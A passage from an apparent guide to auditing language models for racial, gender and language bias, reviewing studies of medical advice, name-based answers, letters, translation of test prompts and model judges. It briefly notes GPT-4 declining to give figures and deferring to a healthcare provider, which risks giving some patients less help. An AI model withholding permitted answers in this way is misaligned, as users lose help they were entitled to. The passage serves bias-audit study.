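| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No definite cost | 16.3% | 29.5% |
| No definite length of stay | 18.8% | 38.3% |
| Correctly predicted death | 59.3% | 31.5% |

GPT-4 often advised the reader to consult a healthcare provider instead of giving figures. To compare costs and hospital stays, the researchers collected ten reports with definite figures for each race and left out the replies without them. If a model declined to answer more often for one race, patients of that race would get less help, and the comparison would not show it. Salinas and colleagues replaced missing numbers with the group's median and reported how many were missing. When the prompt gave no details about the house, 43 of 4,000 replies lacked a number,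 and 31 of those 43 concerned Black sellers.

Several other tests of GPT-4 found no racial gap. Omar and colleagues describe one in which its diagnoses were about equally accurate for all racial groups. They describe another that found no racial bias in diagnosis, although GPT-4 recommended urgent care more often for older people. Young and Matthews summarise a study of pain treatment in which other researchers gave 40 real cases to GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, with each case rewritten for every combination of race and sex. Neither race nor sex affected the models' pain ratings or opioid recommendations.

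Omar and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of demographic bias in medical uses of language models and counted 22 (92%) that found bias. They warn that studies with negative results are less likely to be published. Their count also looks too high. They write that 10 of 11 studies found racial or ethnic bias, but their table lists two of those 11 as finding no significant bias and a third as finding bias only by age. The review is a useful guide to the studies, but 92% is a poor estimate of how often medical models are biased.

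### Pain ratings from 24 model configurations

Young and Matthews ran the largest recent test of this kind in November 2026. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, running some models both with and without a reasoning step before the answer. The models included GPT-4.1 mini and two openly available OpenAI models, but not GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The main test used 50 cases written by a clinician. Each case described a patient in pain and asked whether to offer an opioid and, if so, whether the dose should be low or high. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, either by stating them or by changing the first name. In the versions with names, pronouns still showed the patient's sex. The models had to answer in a fixed format with a pain rating from 0 to 10, a yes or no to the opioid, the dose, and a one-sentence explanation. A second set of six cases described emergencies and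 recovery after surgery.

The researchers tested each group against white men, in 1,386 comparisons. No difference remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six remained significant when they corrected only within each configuration and type of question. In all six, the Black patient received a higher pain rating or more offers of an opioid than the white man. The largest of these differences were 0.17 points in the pain rating and 10 percentage points in how often an opioid was offered. Changing the patient's identity altered an answer only slightly more often than sending the same prompt again.

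The results for the 50 cases are good evidence that any gap in pain ratings is small, because they rule out average differences of more than about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. The evidence for opioids is weaker, because the same cases could rule out only differences of more than about 16 percentage points for every group and configuration, and a gap half that size would matter to patients.

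The cases were also clear-cut. The clinician's reference answer in all 50 was to offer a low dose, and GPT-4.1 mini offered an opioid to 97% of white men when the prompt stated race. A model's slight preference is more likely to change its answer in borderline cases. Because an opioid was always appropriate, the test could not show whether a model is more likely to offer one to some groups when it should refuse.

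The short format made more than 58,000 replies easy to score without human judgement, and it suits a hospital that wants software to return a rating and a dose. But most of the biased content that Yang and colleagues found, such as the invented safari, appeared in long reports, and a reply with four fields has little room for such content. The explanations might have contained some, such as doubts about one patient's account of the pain, but Young and Matthews stored the explanations without analysing them. They acknowledge that the format may suppress a bias that free text would reveal.

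The recommended dose depended far more on the choice of model than on the patient's identity. For the same white men, one model recommended the high dose in 6% of replies and another in 93%, a difference that a hospital could miss if it checked only for racial gaps.

Results from pain cases may not carry over to other medical tasks. In an earlier audit of emergency triage by the same two researchers, changing the patient's gender changed the answer in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases, depending on the model. These figures don't measure a gap between genders, because they count changes in both directions and include changes that would occur if the same prompt were repeated. Young and Matthews also describe a triage study by another group in which a history of psychiatric illness, homelessness or drug use led models to give patients the wrong priority, while race, language and insurance did not.

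### How ChatGPT answers users with different names

In all these tests, the name or label belongs to someone the model is asked to judge. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) instead varied the user's name. They point out that people use chatbots more often to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. ChatGPT can remember a user's name from earlier conversations, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15% of chats.

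The researchers took 1.1 million English prompts from paying ChatGPT users, along with prompts from two public collections. They had OpenAI models answer the same prompt for users with different first names. They then used GPT-4o as a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output, to compare the answers. This also meant that staff did not have to read private conversations.

For each pair of answers, the judge assessed whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype and, if so, which way of assigning them would be harmful. The researchers hid which user had received which answer because the judge otherwise rated almost any difference as harmful, and often still did after they swapped the genders.

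One prompt asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model suggests education projects to 60% of women and 40% of men. If the auditor picks one answer to a woman and one to a man at random, the woman gets education and the man engineering in 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of pairs. The reverse happens in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The researchers subtract the second figure from the first:

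net stereotype rate = 36% − 16% = 20%

If both groups had a 50% chance of either answer, the result would be 25% − 25%, or zero, even though a quarter of the pairs would each look like a stereotype on its own.

On a random sample of prompts, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for all the models, but it was higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate above 2%, the highest in the study. Every other model stayed below 1% on every task. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) gives a maximum of about 1% for older models, but that figure is an average over several tasks within a broad area of use.

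The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of the answers, including their accuracy, by gender or race. Racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes. An exception was restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. The judge agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race, so the racial results are less certain.

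Eloundou and colleagues also compared the same OpenAI models before and after reinforcement learning, a part of post-training that rewards preferred answers. Outsiders cannot make this comparison. Across four models and a set of tasks, net stereotype rates were about 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning. In one example, users named Melissa and Anthony asked GPT-4o mini "What is 44:4". Before this training, the answer to Melissa described a ratio of adults to infants, while the answer to Anthony referred to chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards, both answers said that 44 divided by 4 is 11. This is direct evidence that post-training can reduce stereotypes in text, but it does not establish that post-training caused the preference for women and minorities in some hiring audits.

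The method misses any stereotype that all users receive equally. If a model always makes the engineer in a story a man, whoever asks, the net rate is zero. The method also leaves out differences that the judge does not label harmful, such as more female main characters in stories for women. The study covered only the first message of each conversation, so it could not detect differences that build up over several replies. Most of the prompts are private, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the main analysis, although the company published the instructions needed to test other names and user profiles.

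A rate of 0.1% is too small for any one user to notice, but it would amount to about 1,000 answers in every million. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm those answers do, which the rate does not measure. Career advice that steers a woman away from engineering, for example, does more damage than a clichéd story.

### Letters and simplified reports

Recommendation letters combine the two situations, because the user asks for a text about someone else. Omar and colleagues describe a study by Kaplan and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-3.5 used more words for assertiveness, independence and achievement in letters for men, and more words about relationships with others in letters for women. Salinas and colleagues report that Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, had also found large differences in wording and style between GPT-3.5's letters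 for men and women.

A letter that calls an applicant kind and supportive sounds warm but could be the weaker letter for a job that requires leadership. An auditor therefore needs to count particular kinds of words or ask employers which applicant they would interview.

Texts generated for patients of different races may show no difference in general tone. Hanna and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the records of 100 patients with HIV four times, changing only the race or ethnicity. In their review, Omar and colleagues report that the resulting texts did not differ significantly in how positive or subjective they were. But in another study they reviewed, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simplified radiology reports, and the reading level of the simplified reports differed by the patient's race. Simpler wording might help a patient or might leave out something important, so the difference alone does not establish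 which patients received the better text.

### Direct questions and indirect tests

Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that GPT-4 could pass direct tests for bias and still show strong stereotyped associations in indirect tests.

A direct test might ask a model whether women are worse at science than men. An indirect test might give the model a man's name, a woman's name and a list of words such as "physics" and "poetry", and ask it to match each word with a name. If the model matches "physics" with the man's name far more often than with the woman's, it has associated science with men, even though no single answer is openly prejudiced. Psychologists have long used a related method, the Implicit Association Test, because people may hide a prejudice or not know they have it.

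Another indirect test uses an ambiguous sentence such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", where "she" could be the doctor or the nurse. Eloundou and colleagues cite a study by Kotek and colleagues (2023), in which language models were three to six times more likely to choose the occupation stereotypically associated with the pronoun's gender.

The way developers train models may explain these results. A model first learns which words tend to occur together from a huge amount of text, which includes many male engineers and female nurses. Post-training then rewards good answers to a much smaller set of prompts. That set probably includes questions about whether women can do science, where the right answer is easy to recognise. A request for a bicycle price from Lakisha Washington does not look like a question about race, so training on direct questions may have little effect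 on the answer. Partly for this reason, Salinas and colleagues used names instead of stating race.

However, a model's associations do not always affect its decisions. According to Eloundou and colleagues, Bai's team found significant biases in the decisions of GPT-4 and other models, but Morehouse and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's associations did not strongly affect tasks such as evaluating cover letters. In the pain audit, Young and Matthews expected names to reveal a disadvantage for Black and Hispanic patients that explicit labels had hidden, but they found none. Word-matching tests can suggest which stereotypes to look for, but auditors have to ask the model for a salary or prescription to learn whether those stereotypes change it.

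## Translating a prompt without changing the test

In the audits described so far, researchers changed a name, a pronoun or a label and left the rest of the prompt alone. Comparing languages requires changing every word, and a translation can also alter the applicant's apparent gender, the country the model assumes, or how polite the request sounds. To limit these changes, an auditor finalizes the source text before having it translated, asks native speakers to check the translation, translates it back into the original language, and keeps every other setting the same.

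### Fixing the source text

The auditor should finish the English version before anyone translates it, because if a later correction reaches only some of the languages, the versions will no longer match. She should also remove anything that makes sense in only one country. In *MBBQ*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) adapted an American set of questions about stereotypes for Dutch, Spanish and Turkish. They replaced phrases such as "calling 911" with more international ones, partly to prevent literal translations.

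It also helps to list the facts that every version must state, such as a female applicant, a loan of €10,000 and an income of €2,500 a month. Translators often leave out what seems obvious, and without a list the checkers may not notice.

### "She is applying for a loan" in three languages

| Sentence | What it says about gender |
|---|---|
| She is applying for a loan. | A woman |
| Ella está solicitando un préstamo. | A woman |
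| Está solicitando un préstamo. | Nothing: he, she or a formal "you" |
| O, kredi başvurusunda bulunuyor. | Nothing |
| Kredi başvurusunda bulunuyor. | Nothing |

Spanish speakers usually drop subject pronouns, so the more natural of the two Spanish sentences is the one that doesn't specify gender. Keeping "ella" preserves the gender but adds emphasis, as if to contrast her with someone else. According to *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023), the Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he", "she" or singular "they", and speakers can drop it too.

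If the auditor sends "he" and "she" versions in all three languages, the two Turkish prompts will be identical. The auditor will then find no gender gap in Turkish beyond the noise floor, even if the model treats men and women differently.

The remedy is to change the English prompt so that a noun states the gender in all three languages. "A woman is applying for a loan" becomes "Una mujer está solicitando un préstamo" and "Bir kadın kredi başvurusunda bulunuyor". The noun has to appear in every language, not just in Turkish, because it signals gender more explicitly than a pronoun, and more explicit signals tend to produce larger gaps.

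Translation software can also translate the male and female versions of a prompt differently. *Examining Covert Gender Bias* (2021) found that commercial systems translating between Turkish and English were more likely to leave gender unmarked when the subject was male. If the Turkish prompt has "woman engineer" in one version and only "engineer" in the other, the auditor is comparing a woman with a person of unstated gender rather than with a man.

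### When grammar adds a gender

The opposite problem arises when the English is neutral. "I am self-employed" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, but in Spanish the speaker is either "autónomo" or "autónoma". If the translation software uses the masculine form, the auditor compares an applicant of unknown gender in English with a man in Spanish. She can often avoid this with a neutral wording, such as "Trabajo por cuenta propia" ("I work on my own account").

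How often this happens depends on the language. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 European languages. Twenty mark gender on nouns, adjectives or verbs. Six, including English, mark it only on pronouns. The other four, Turkish, Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian, mark it in none of these ways.

The researchers also devised a test that auditors can use. They attributed each neutral English sentence to a man and then to a woman ("The man said: ..."), translated both versions, and compared the results. If the translated sentences are the same, the sentence is neutral in that language. If they differ slightly, the grammar probably reveals the speaker's gender. Professional translators agreed with 95.9% of the labels in a sample. However, the test can fail. For "I asked the artist on a date", Google Translate changed the artist's gender in some languages, apparently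 because it treated the couple as a man and a woman.

### Checking with native speakers

A native speaker should read the translation before seeing the English and answer four questions: What is the applicant's gender? Which country is this? How formal is it? Does anything sound translated? The question about formality matters because English has one "you", while a translator into Spanish or Turkish has to choose between a familiar and a polite form, which may change the tone of the model's reply.

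The checks can be cheap. Rowe and colleagues paid a translation company £1,479 to assess 100 sentences in each of 29 languages, or about 51p per sentence.

Checkers should see the finished prompts, not only a template with a gap for the name or group. In French, "Les femmes sont gentilles" ("Women are nice") becomes "Les hommes sont gentils" for men, so changing only the noun leaves the adjective wrong. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of tests in Icelandic, cites evidence that translating whole sentences gives more reliable results than translating templates. Neplenbroek and colleagues used templates because the machine translations of their individual questions were poor and there were too many for people to check. In an audit with a few dozen prompts, people can check every translation.

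Native speakers can also judge whether a question still tests the same thing. *MBBQ* started from an American set of 325 templates. It dropped all 150 about race, religion and nationality, and those that used proper names, then kept only stereotypes that native speakers recognised in all four languages, which left 98 templates. Most of the later cuts came from the Turkish checks, which kept six of the 25 templates about sexual orientation.

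### Translating back

In back-translation, someone who has not seen the original translates the text back into English, and the auditor compares the two English versions. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) traces the method to a 1970 paper by Brislin. Back-translation catches missing sentences and wrong numbers well, but it can hide the loss of gender. Turkish pronouns don't mark gender, so a translator has to choose an English one, and translation software tends to follow stereotypes. *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns* (2023) found that ChatGPT turned neutral pronouns into "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses. If the original prompt describes a loan applicant as a nurse and uses "she", the back-translation will also use "she", and the auditor will see a match even though the Turkish prompt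 never stated a gender.

A similarity score can miss errors too. For *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) translated 600 English questions into 12 languages, generating 32 candidate translations per question in each language. They translated each candidate back into English four times and used a program to score the results against the original, with 1 meaning identical. The translations they chose averaged 0.928.

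One of their questions was "How can I ask my parents to respect my privacy?" The fifth-ranked Korean candidate means "How will my parents respect my privacy?", which is a different question, yet it scored 0.929. The winning candidate uses a blunt written style and the plain word for parents instead of the respectful one Koreans would normally use. A more natural and polite version ranked second, scoring 0.004 lower. English does not mark this kind of politeness, so back-translation cannot detect its loss.

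### Keeping everything else the same

The model snapshot, the temperature and any standing instructions should match across languages, and the auditor should collect all the replies in the same period. The same setting can still affect languages differently. Many languages need more tokens than English for the same content, so a limit on reply length that suits English may cut off the Turkish answers. An instruction such as "Reply with a number only" needs to be translated as carefully as the question.

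The result of an audit can also depend on how the prompt is worded in each language. Suppose a model recommends an average loan of €10,200 in English, €9,800 with one good Spanish translation and €10,300 with another. The auditor would report that Spanish speakers get €400 less or €100 more, depending on which translation she used. She therefore needs several independent translations of each prompt and several English wordings.

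Even small translation errors affect test results. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) found that models scored lower on questions with translation errors, even after allowing for whether they had answered the English original correctly. Translation errors therefore account for some of what looks like weaker performance in a language.

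Neplenbroek and colleagues made a control version of their questions, replacing the stereotyped groups with two ordinary first names, to separate prejudice from poor comprehension. If a model also gets the control questions wrong in Turkish, a stereotype does not explain the errors.

### A language also suggests a country

A prompt in Turkish suggests a user in Turkey, with Turkish banks, Turkish law and prices in lira. If a prompt mentions "a loan of 10,000" without a currency, the model may interpret this as lira in Turkish and dollars in English. The dollar loan is far larger, so a different answer could be correct. Spanish is less specific because it is an official language in about twenty countries, but a single word can narrow down the location. A computer is usually an "ordenador" in Spain and a "computadora" in Mexico.

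The auditor can state the currency in every version and then test the effect of the country separately. In this invented example, the figures are average recommended loans:

| Prompt language | No place stated | Ankara stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | €10,000 | €7,500 |
| Turkish | €7,600 | €7,400 |

When neither prompt names a place, the Turkish prompt gets €2,400 less. Adding Ankara to both reduces the gap to €100, so most of it came from the country the model had assumed. The €2,400 still matters to Turkish speakers who leave out their location, because they would get the lower figure.

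Even when a prompt states a place, its language can still suggest who is writing. A Turkish prompt about a bank in Chicago suggests an immigrant, and an English prompt about a bank in Ankara suggests a foreigner. In the United States, writing in Spanish signals ethnicity. No wording can remove these signals, because language is the variable being tested.

Racial categories are even harder to translate. "Hispanic" is an American category that makes little sense in Spain, and the groups that matter in Singapore are Chinese, Malay and Indian. Names have the same problem. Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington are both foreigners in a Turkish loan application, so a gap in how the model treats them would be little evidence of how it treats minorities in Turkey. To measure that, an auditor has to choose groups and names with help from people who live there, and should not compare the size of the resulting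 gap directly with an American one.

### Translated tests and locally written ones

Translating a test keeps its content the same, but the result may sound foreign or concern things few local people care about. Locally written tests avoid this. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) cites research by Wu and colleagues in which translated tests had a correlation of 0.47 with local people's judgements, compared with 0.68 for locally written tests.

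That is a good reason to use local tests to choose a model for Turkish users, but it does not make them better for comparing languages. If a model scores 80% on an English exam and 70% on a different exam written in Turkey, the Turkish exam may be harder. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared native tests with translated substitutes in seven pairings and found that the substitute's value depended on how much the content and its local references overlapped. A translated arithmetic test probably loses little, whereas a translated test of tenancy law could be useless.

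*SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. A team of 43 native and fluent speakers of 16 languages wrote down stereotypes they knew from places where they had lived. They translated each one into English and from there into the other languages, then marked the regions where they recognised it. The dataset has 304 stereotypes covering 37 regions. "Kids are pure at heart", for instance, started in Hindi and was recognised in more than 30 regions. The team also wrote 443 contrasting statements that differ in one detail, such as "Girls like blue" for "Boys like blue".

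The regional labels are the most useful part for an auditor, who can use them to limit a comparison to stereotypes that exist in both regions. Gender stereotypes were by far the most widely shared, which suggests that a gender audit will transfer better to other regions than a racial one.

The set also has weaknesses. Every translation passed through English, with the risks already described. Some entries are sayings, and a model may assign a high probability to "Boys will be boys" in English because that exact phrase appeared many times in its training data, while a literal translation is not a set phrase. The set covers no region in sub-Saharan Africa.

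### The languages of the prompt, the response and the reasoning

The prompt language is the language of the request, and the response language is the language of the answer. They usually match, but they don't have to. Newer models may also write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes in a different language from both. An auditor who finds a difference between English and Spanish can trace its source by changing one of these at a time:

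| Question | Reasoning | Answer | What differs from an all-English test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, translated to Spanish and back | English | English | Only damage from translation |
| Spanish | English | English | Prompt language |
| English | English | Spanish | Response language |
| English | Spanish | English | Reasoning language |
| Spanish | Spanish | Spanish | All three |

Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, varied only the response language. They prompted GPT-5 mini in English to write persuasive messages in one of 16 languages, which avoided errors from translating the prompt. The model that judged the messages rated the Japanese ones as more formal and polite than the English ones. This design fits the case of someone who asks in English for a letter in another language, but it can't detect an effect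 of asking in that other language.

The reasoning language is the hardest to control. A model may reason in English even when the auditor instructs it to use another language, and she can't always check because many developers show users only a summary of the reasoning.

### A native-speaker persona is not a translation

Some researchers avoid translation by telling the model, in English, to answer as a native speaker of another language. Won and Hu tested this method in August 2026 with 600 questions from a public forum about work, friends, relationships and family. They gave the questions to eight models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 but not GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

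GPT-4o scored the answers for practical guidance, such as planning what to say or anticipating how the other person might react. In a separate test, the models had to choose between confronting someone, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation. The table gives averages over the 12 other languages, with practical guidance as a standardised difference from the English answers:

| Condition | Practical guidance | Chose confrontation |
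|---|---|---|
| English question and answer | 0 | 34.1% |
| Question translated and back, English answer | −0.09 | 35.4% |
| Question in the other language, English answer | −0.32 | 30.1% |
| Question and answer in the other language | −0.54 | 28.8% |
| English question, native-speaker persona | −0.98 | 32.3% |

Using back-translated questions made little difference, so meaning lost in translation probably explains only a small part of the drop in guidance. Asking in the other language lowered guidance further, and answering in that language lowered it again. However, those answers had to be translated into English for scoring, which may have removed some detail.

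The persona was a poor substitute for actually changing the language. It reduced practical guidance far more, but produced only about a third of the shift away from confrontation. Answers with the persona also used more friendly and supportive words but focused less on the relationship in question. The pattern varied by model. Claude Opus 4.6 chose confrontation in 19.3% of cases when asked in the other language and 30.4% with the persona, while two of the three Gemma models chose it slightly less often with the persona.

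The main results held when Won and Hu kept only the 56% of translations with back-translation scores of at least 0.95, and when they reworded the persona. But the instructions may not have matched across languages. The English prompts told the models to give only the direct answer and not explain. Won and Hu describe using the same instruction in the other languages, but their list of the wording used contains only the equivalent of "Respond." If the models received the short version, the lack of an instruction not to explain could account for some of the extra guidance in the native-language answers. Won and Hu also acknowledge that the study cannot establish which advice is closer to what real Korean or Turkish speakers would give.

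### The same names in another script

A translated prompt may also need its names in a different script. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, tested this with GPT-4o mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. They combined 100 first names and 50 surnames for each of nine groups: Chinese, Indian, Iranian, Jewish, Russian, Thai, white American, Black American and Hispanic. Given only a name, the models had to predict the person's maths competition score and rate how authentic the person was.

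The researchers used English prompts with names in the Latin alphabet, and Chinese and Thai prompts with names in either the Latin alphabet or the local script. Testing 45,000 names across five combinations of language and script, two questions and two models produced 900,000 responses.

For maths, changing only the prompt language made little difference to how GPT-4o mini ranked the nine groups. When names stayed in the Latin alphabet, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.94 across English, Chinese and Thai prompts. Changing the names' script had a larger effect, with an average correlation of 0.66 between rankings with Latin and local scripts. In Thai prompts, Chinese names fell from first to sixth when written in Thai script instead of the Latin alphabet. White names rose from third to first when written in Chinese or Thai script.

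DeepSeek's maths rankings hardly changed, with Chinese names first and Russian names second in every condition. Its authenticity ratings were less stable, and Thai names rose from fifth to first when the prompt was in Thai and the names were in Thai script.

For GPT-4o mini's maths results, a correlation of 0.66 means that the order changed noticeably, but groups near the top tended to stay there. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo describe some of the rankings as "inversely correlated", which is too strong for these results. Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps, so a fall from first to sixth could reflect a difference of many points or very few.

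Transliterating a name may change what it signals as well as how the model rates it. Chinese characters distinguish names that look identical in the Latin alphabet, and a Chinese name in Thai script could belong to a Thai citizen of Chinese descent. An auditor should therefore repeat the manipulation check in each script. If the model identifies names as Chinese less often in Thai script, their lower ranking may only reflect a weaker signal.

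## Scoring answers written in different languages

If a model replies with a number, an auditor can compare its English and Turkish replies directly. If it replies with advice, a letter or an explanation, a person or a program has to score the reply first. When the English answers score higher, they may be better, or the scorer may treat English differently, and the auditor can't tell which from the scores alone.

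### Measurement invariance

A scoring method has measurement invariance across languages if equally good answers get the same score on average, whichever language they are in. Suppose a model gives equally good advice in English and Turkish, worth 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. The auditor has a model judge score it, and this judge adds 0.3 points to anything in English. She then finds averages of 4.1 and 3.8:

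measured gap = true gap + scorer's bias = 0 + 0.3

The whole English advantage comes from the judge's bias toward English. Scoring 10,000 more answers would only give the auditor a smaller p-value for a gap that doesn't exist. A judge biased against English could just as easily hide a real advantage.

Biases of this size do occur. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had model judges score the same answers in 23 languages. On a five-point scale, average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the most generously and most strictly scored languages. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the difference was 0.63 points on one set of answers and 0.55 on another, and English was among the three most strictly scored languages both times. An auditor who used that judge would probably underestimate any English advantage.

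The researchers compare these scores to restaurant ratings. On the Japanese site Tabelog, 3.5 stars is excellent, while 4.5 is ordinary on Google Maps in the United States, yet both sites could rank the same two restaurants in the same order. Judges are often tested on whether they pick the better of two answers, but this doesn't show whether their scores are comparable across languages. One judge in the study picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But with the same pass mark for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

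Some judges received their instructions in the language they were scoring, which may have caused part of the shift. The language of the instructions can't have caused all of it, because the scores of judges who received no scoring instructions shifted too.

### Choosing a scorer

Asking for a salary or a yes/no answer avoids most of the problem, since the reply leaves little to interpret. A program still has to read the reply correctly, because "1.500" means one and a half in the United States and fifteen hundred in Turkey or Spain. A fixed format also can't show how useful an explanation is or how warm a letter sounds.

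Keyword matching works for a name or a date, but it can fail when grammar changes a word's form or meaning. A program that looks for the Turkish stem "öner" to find recommendations would count both "öneriyorum" ("I recommend") and "önermiyorum" ("I don't recommend"). In Spanish, a search for the stem "recomend" would miss "recomiendo" ("I recommend").

Sentiment software measures how positive the wording is, so it can only help score warmth. Programs that count positive and negative words measure even positivity poorly. *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (Rathje, Mirea and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on 213 English news headlines, such programs' scores had an average correlation of 0.28 with human ratings, compared with 0.63 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.69 for GPT-4. Differing conventions of politeness also complicate comparisons between languages. A formal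 French letter may end by assuring the reader of the writer's "sentiments distingués" even when it rejects an application.

Native speakers understand the answers best. But if Turks score the Turkish answers and Americans the English ones, a gap in scores may only reflect how the two groups use the scale, as with the restaurant sites. Human raters are also expensive. Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, hired three raters per text at starting rates of $14 to $30 an hour.

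A model judge is far cheaper. Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, paid between $0.82 and $5.01 per thousand verdicts from GPT-6.1, depending on the task. But the judge may have its own language bias.

An auditor can translate all the answers into English, as Won and Hu did with their advice answers, so that one scorer can work in a single language. However, only the non-English answers are then translated, which may fix clumsy sentences or create new ones. Translating the English answers into Turkish and back makes the treatment more equal, but it may obscure real differences in both sets.

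For decisions about people, a number or a yes/no answer is usually the best choice. Judging quality or warmth means reading the text, and for more than a few hundred answers a model judge will usually do the reading.

### "Does the Judge Prefer English?"

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, June 2026) tested whether four model judges would reach the same verdicts in English and Chinese. It used all 419 items of LLMBar, a public set of cases for checking judges. Each item has an instruction, two answers, and a label marking the answer that follows the instruction better. The answers in 319 items come from sets designed to mislead a judge.

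GPT-4.1 mini translated every item into Chinese and into the mixture of Chinese and English that many people use online. Yin told it to preserve every mistake, because correcting the worse answer would make the label wrong. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could choose either answer or a tie. They were instructed not to favour a language.

A separate tie test compared the better answer in English with its Chinese translation, so the right verdict was a tie. Each judge gave eight verdicts per item, and the study has 13,408 verdicts in total. In the accuracy figures below, a tie counts as half right.

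| Judge | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Chinese | Verdicts that changed in Chinese | Tie test: tie | Tie test: chose English | Tie test: chose Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 14.4% | 95.6% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 14.2% | 82.3% | 2.6% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 11.1% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

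With the mixed text, 10.7% to 12.9% of verdicts changed. The mixture also made the judges more sensitive to the order of the answers. On average, swapping the order changed 12.1% of verdicts in English, 14.9% in Chinese and 18.1% in mixed text.

Translating an item into Chinese changed 12.7% of verdicts on average, hardly more than swapping two English answers did. Yin did not send the same English comparison twice, so an unknown number of verdicts might have changed even without translation.

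The loss of accuracy is better evidence of a language effect, because random changes would make about as many verdicts right as wrong. With GPT-4.1 mini, about 10% of verdicts went from right to wrong in Chinese and only 4% from wrong to right. Yin's significance tests treat the two orderings of each item as independent, which overstates certainty. The drop for GPT-4.1 mini is large enough that this doesn't matter, but the smaller drop for DeepSeek is less certain.

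Part of the drop may come from the translations, which no bilingual person checked. An automatic check flagged 19 items for problems such as changed numbers or missing text. Without those items, 9.8% to 13.8% of verdicts still changed in Chinese.

The tie test found no systematic preference for English. Most verdicts were ties, and when the four judges did choose, they all picked the Chinese version more often. But a judge that sees both versions together can recognise them as the same answer, and allowing ties hides small preferences, as it did when Chen and Xiao's models compared résumés. The same judge might still give the two versions different scores, such as 4.1 and 3.8, if it scored them separately.

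Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found a preference for English. Their seven judges, including GPT-5.1, had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to an exam question, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer, right or wrong. When the question was in the other language, some still favoured English and others favoured that language. These judges could not declare a tie, which may explain much of the difference from Yin's result.

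Model judges can therefore be biased towards English answers, against them or not at all, depending on the model and the task. An auditor has to test her own judge on the kind of answers she wants to score, rather than reuse a correction from another study.

### GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 as raters in 12 languages

Rathje and colleagues compared three OpenAI models with human raters on about 48,000 short texts, mostly tweets and Reddit comments. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's labels that were correct with the share of texts deserving a given label that received it. A perfect score is 1.

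| Task and language | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, neutral or negative: English | 0.685 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
| Arabic | 0.720 | 0.707 | 0.690 |
| Average of eight African languages | 0.455 | 0.520 | 0.600 |
| Amharic | 0.226 | 0.609 | 0.646 |
| Tsonga | 0.281 | 0.302 | 0.448 |
| Main emotion: English | 0.720 | 0.779 | 0.782 |
| Indonesian | 0.678 | 0.740 | 0.785 |

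The models also recognised offensive tweets about equally well in English and Turkish, so they could be used to rate simple qualities in widely spoken languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo was too inaccurate in the African languages to use in an audit, though the later models were much more accurate.

Each language had different tweets and different raters, so the scores don't establish measurement invariance. Arabic may have scored higher than English only because its tweets were easier to classify. F1 also doesn't show whether a model's mistakes cancel out or all make one language's tweets look more positive.

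To test reliability, the researchers ran GPT-4 Turbo on the African tweets twice, a day apart, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

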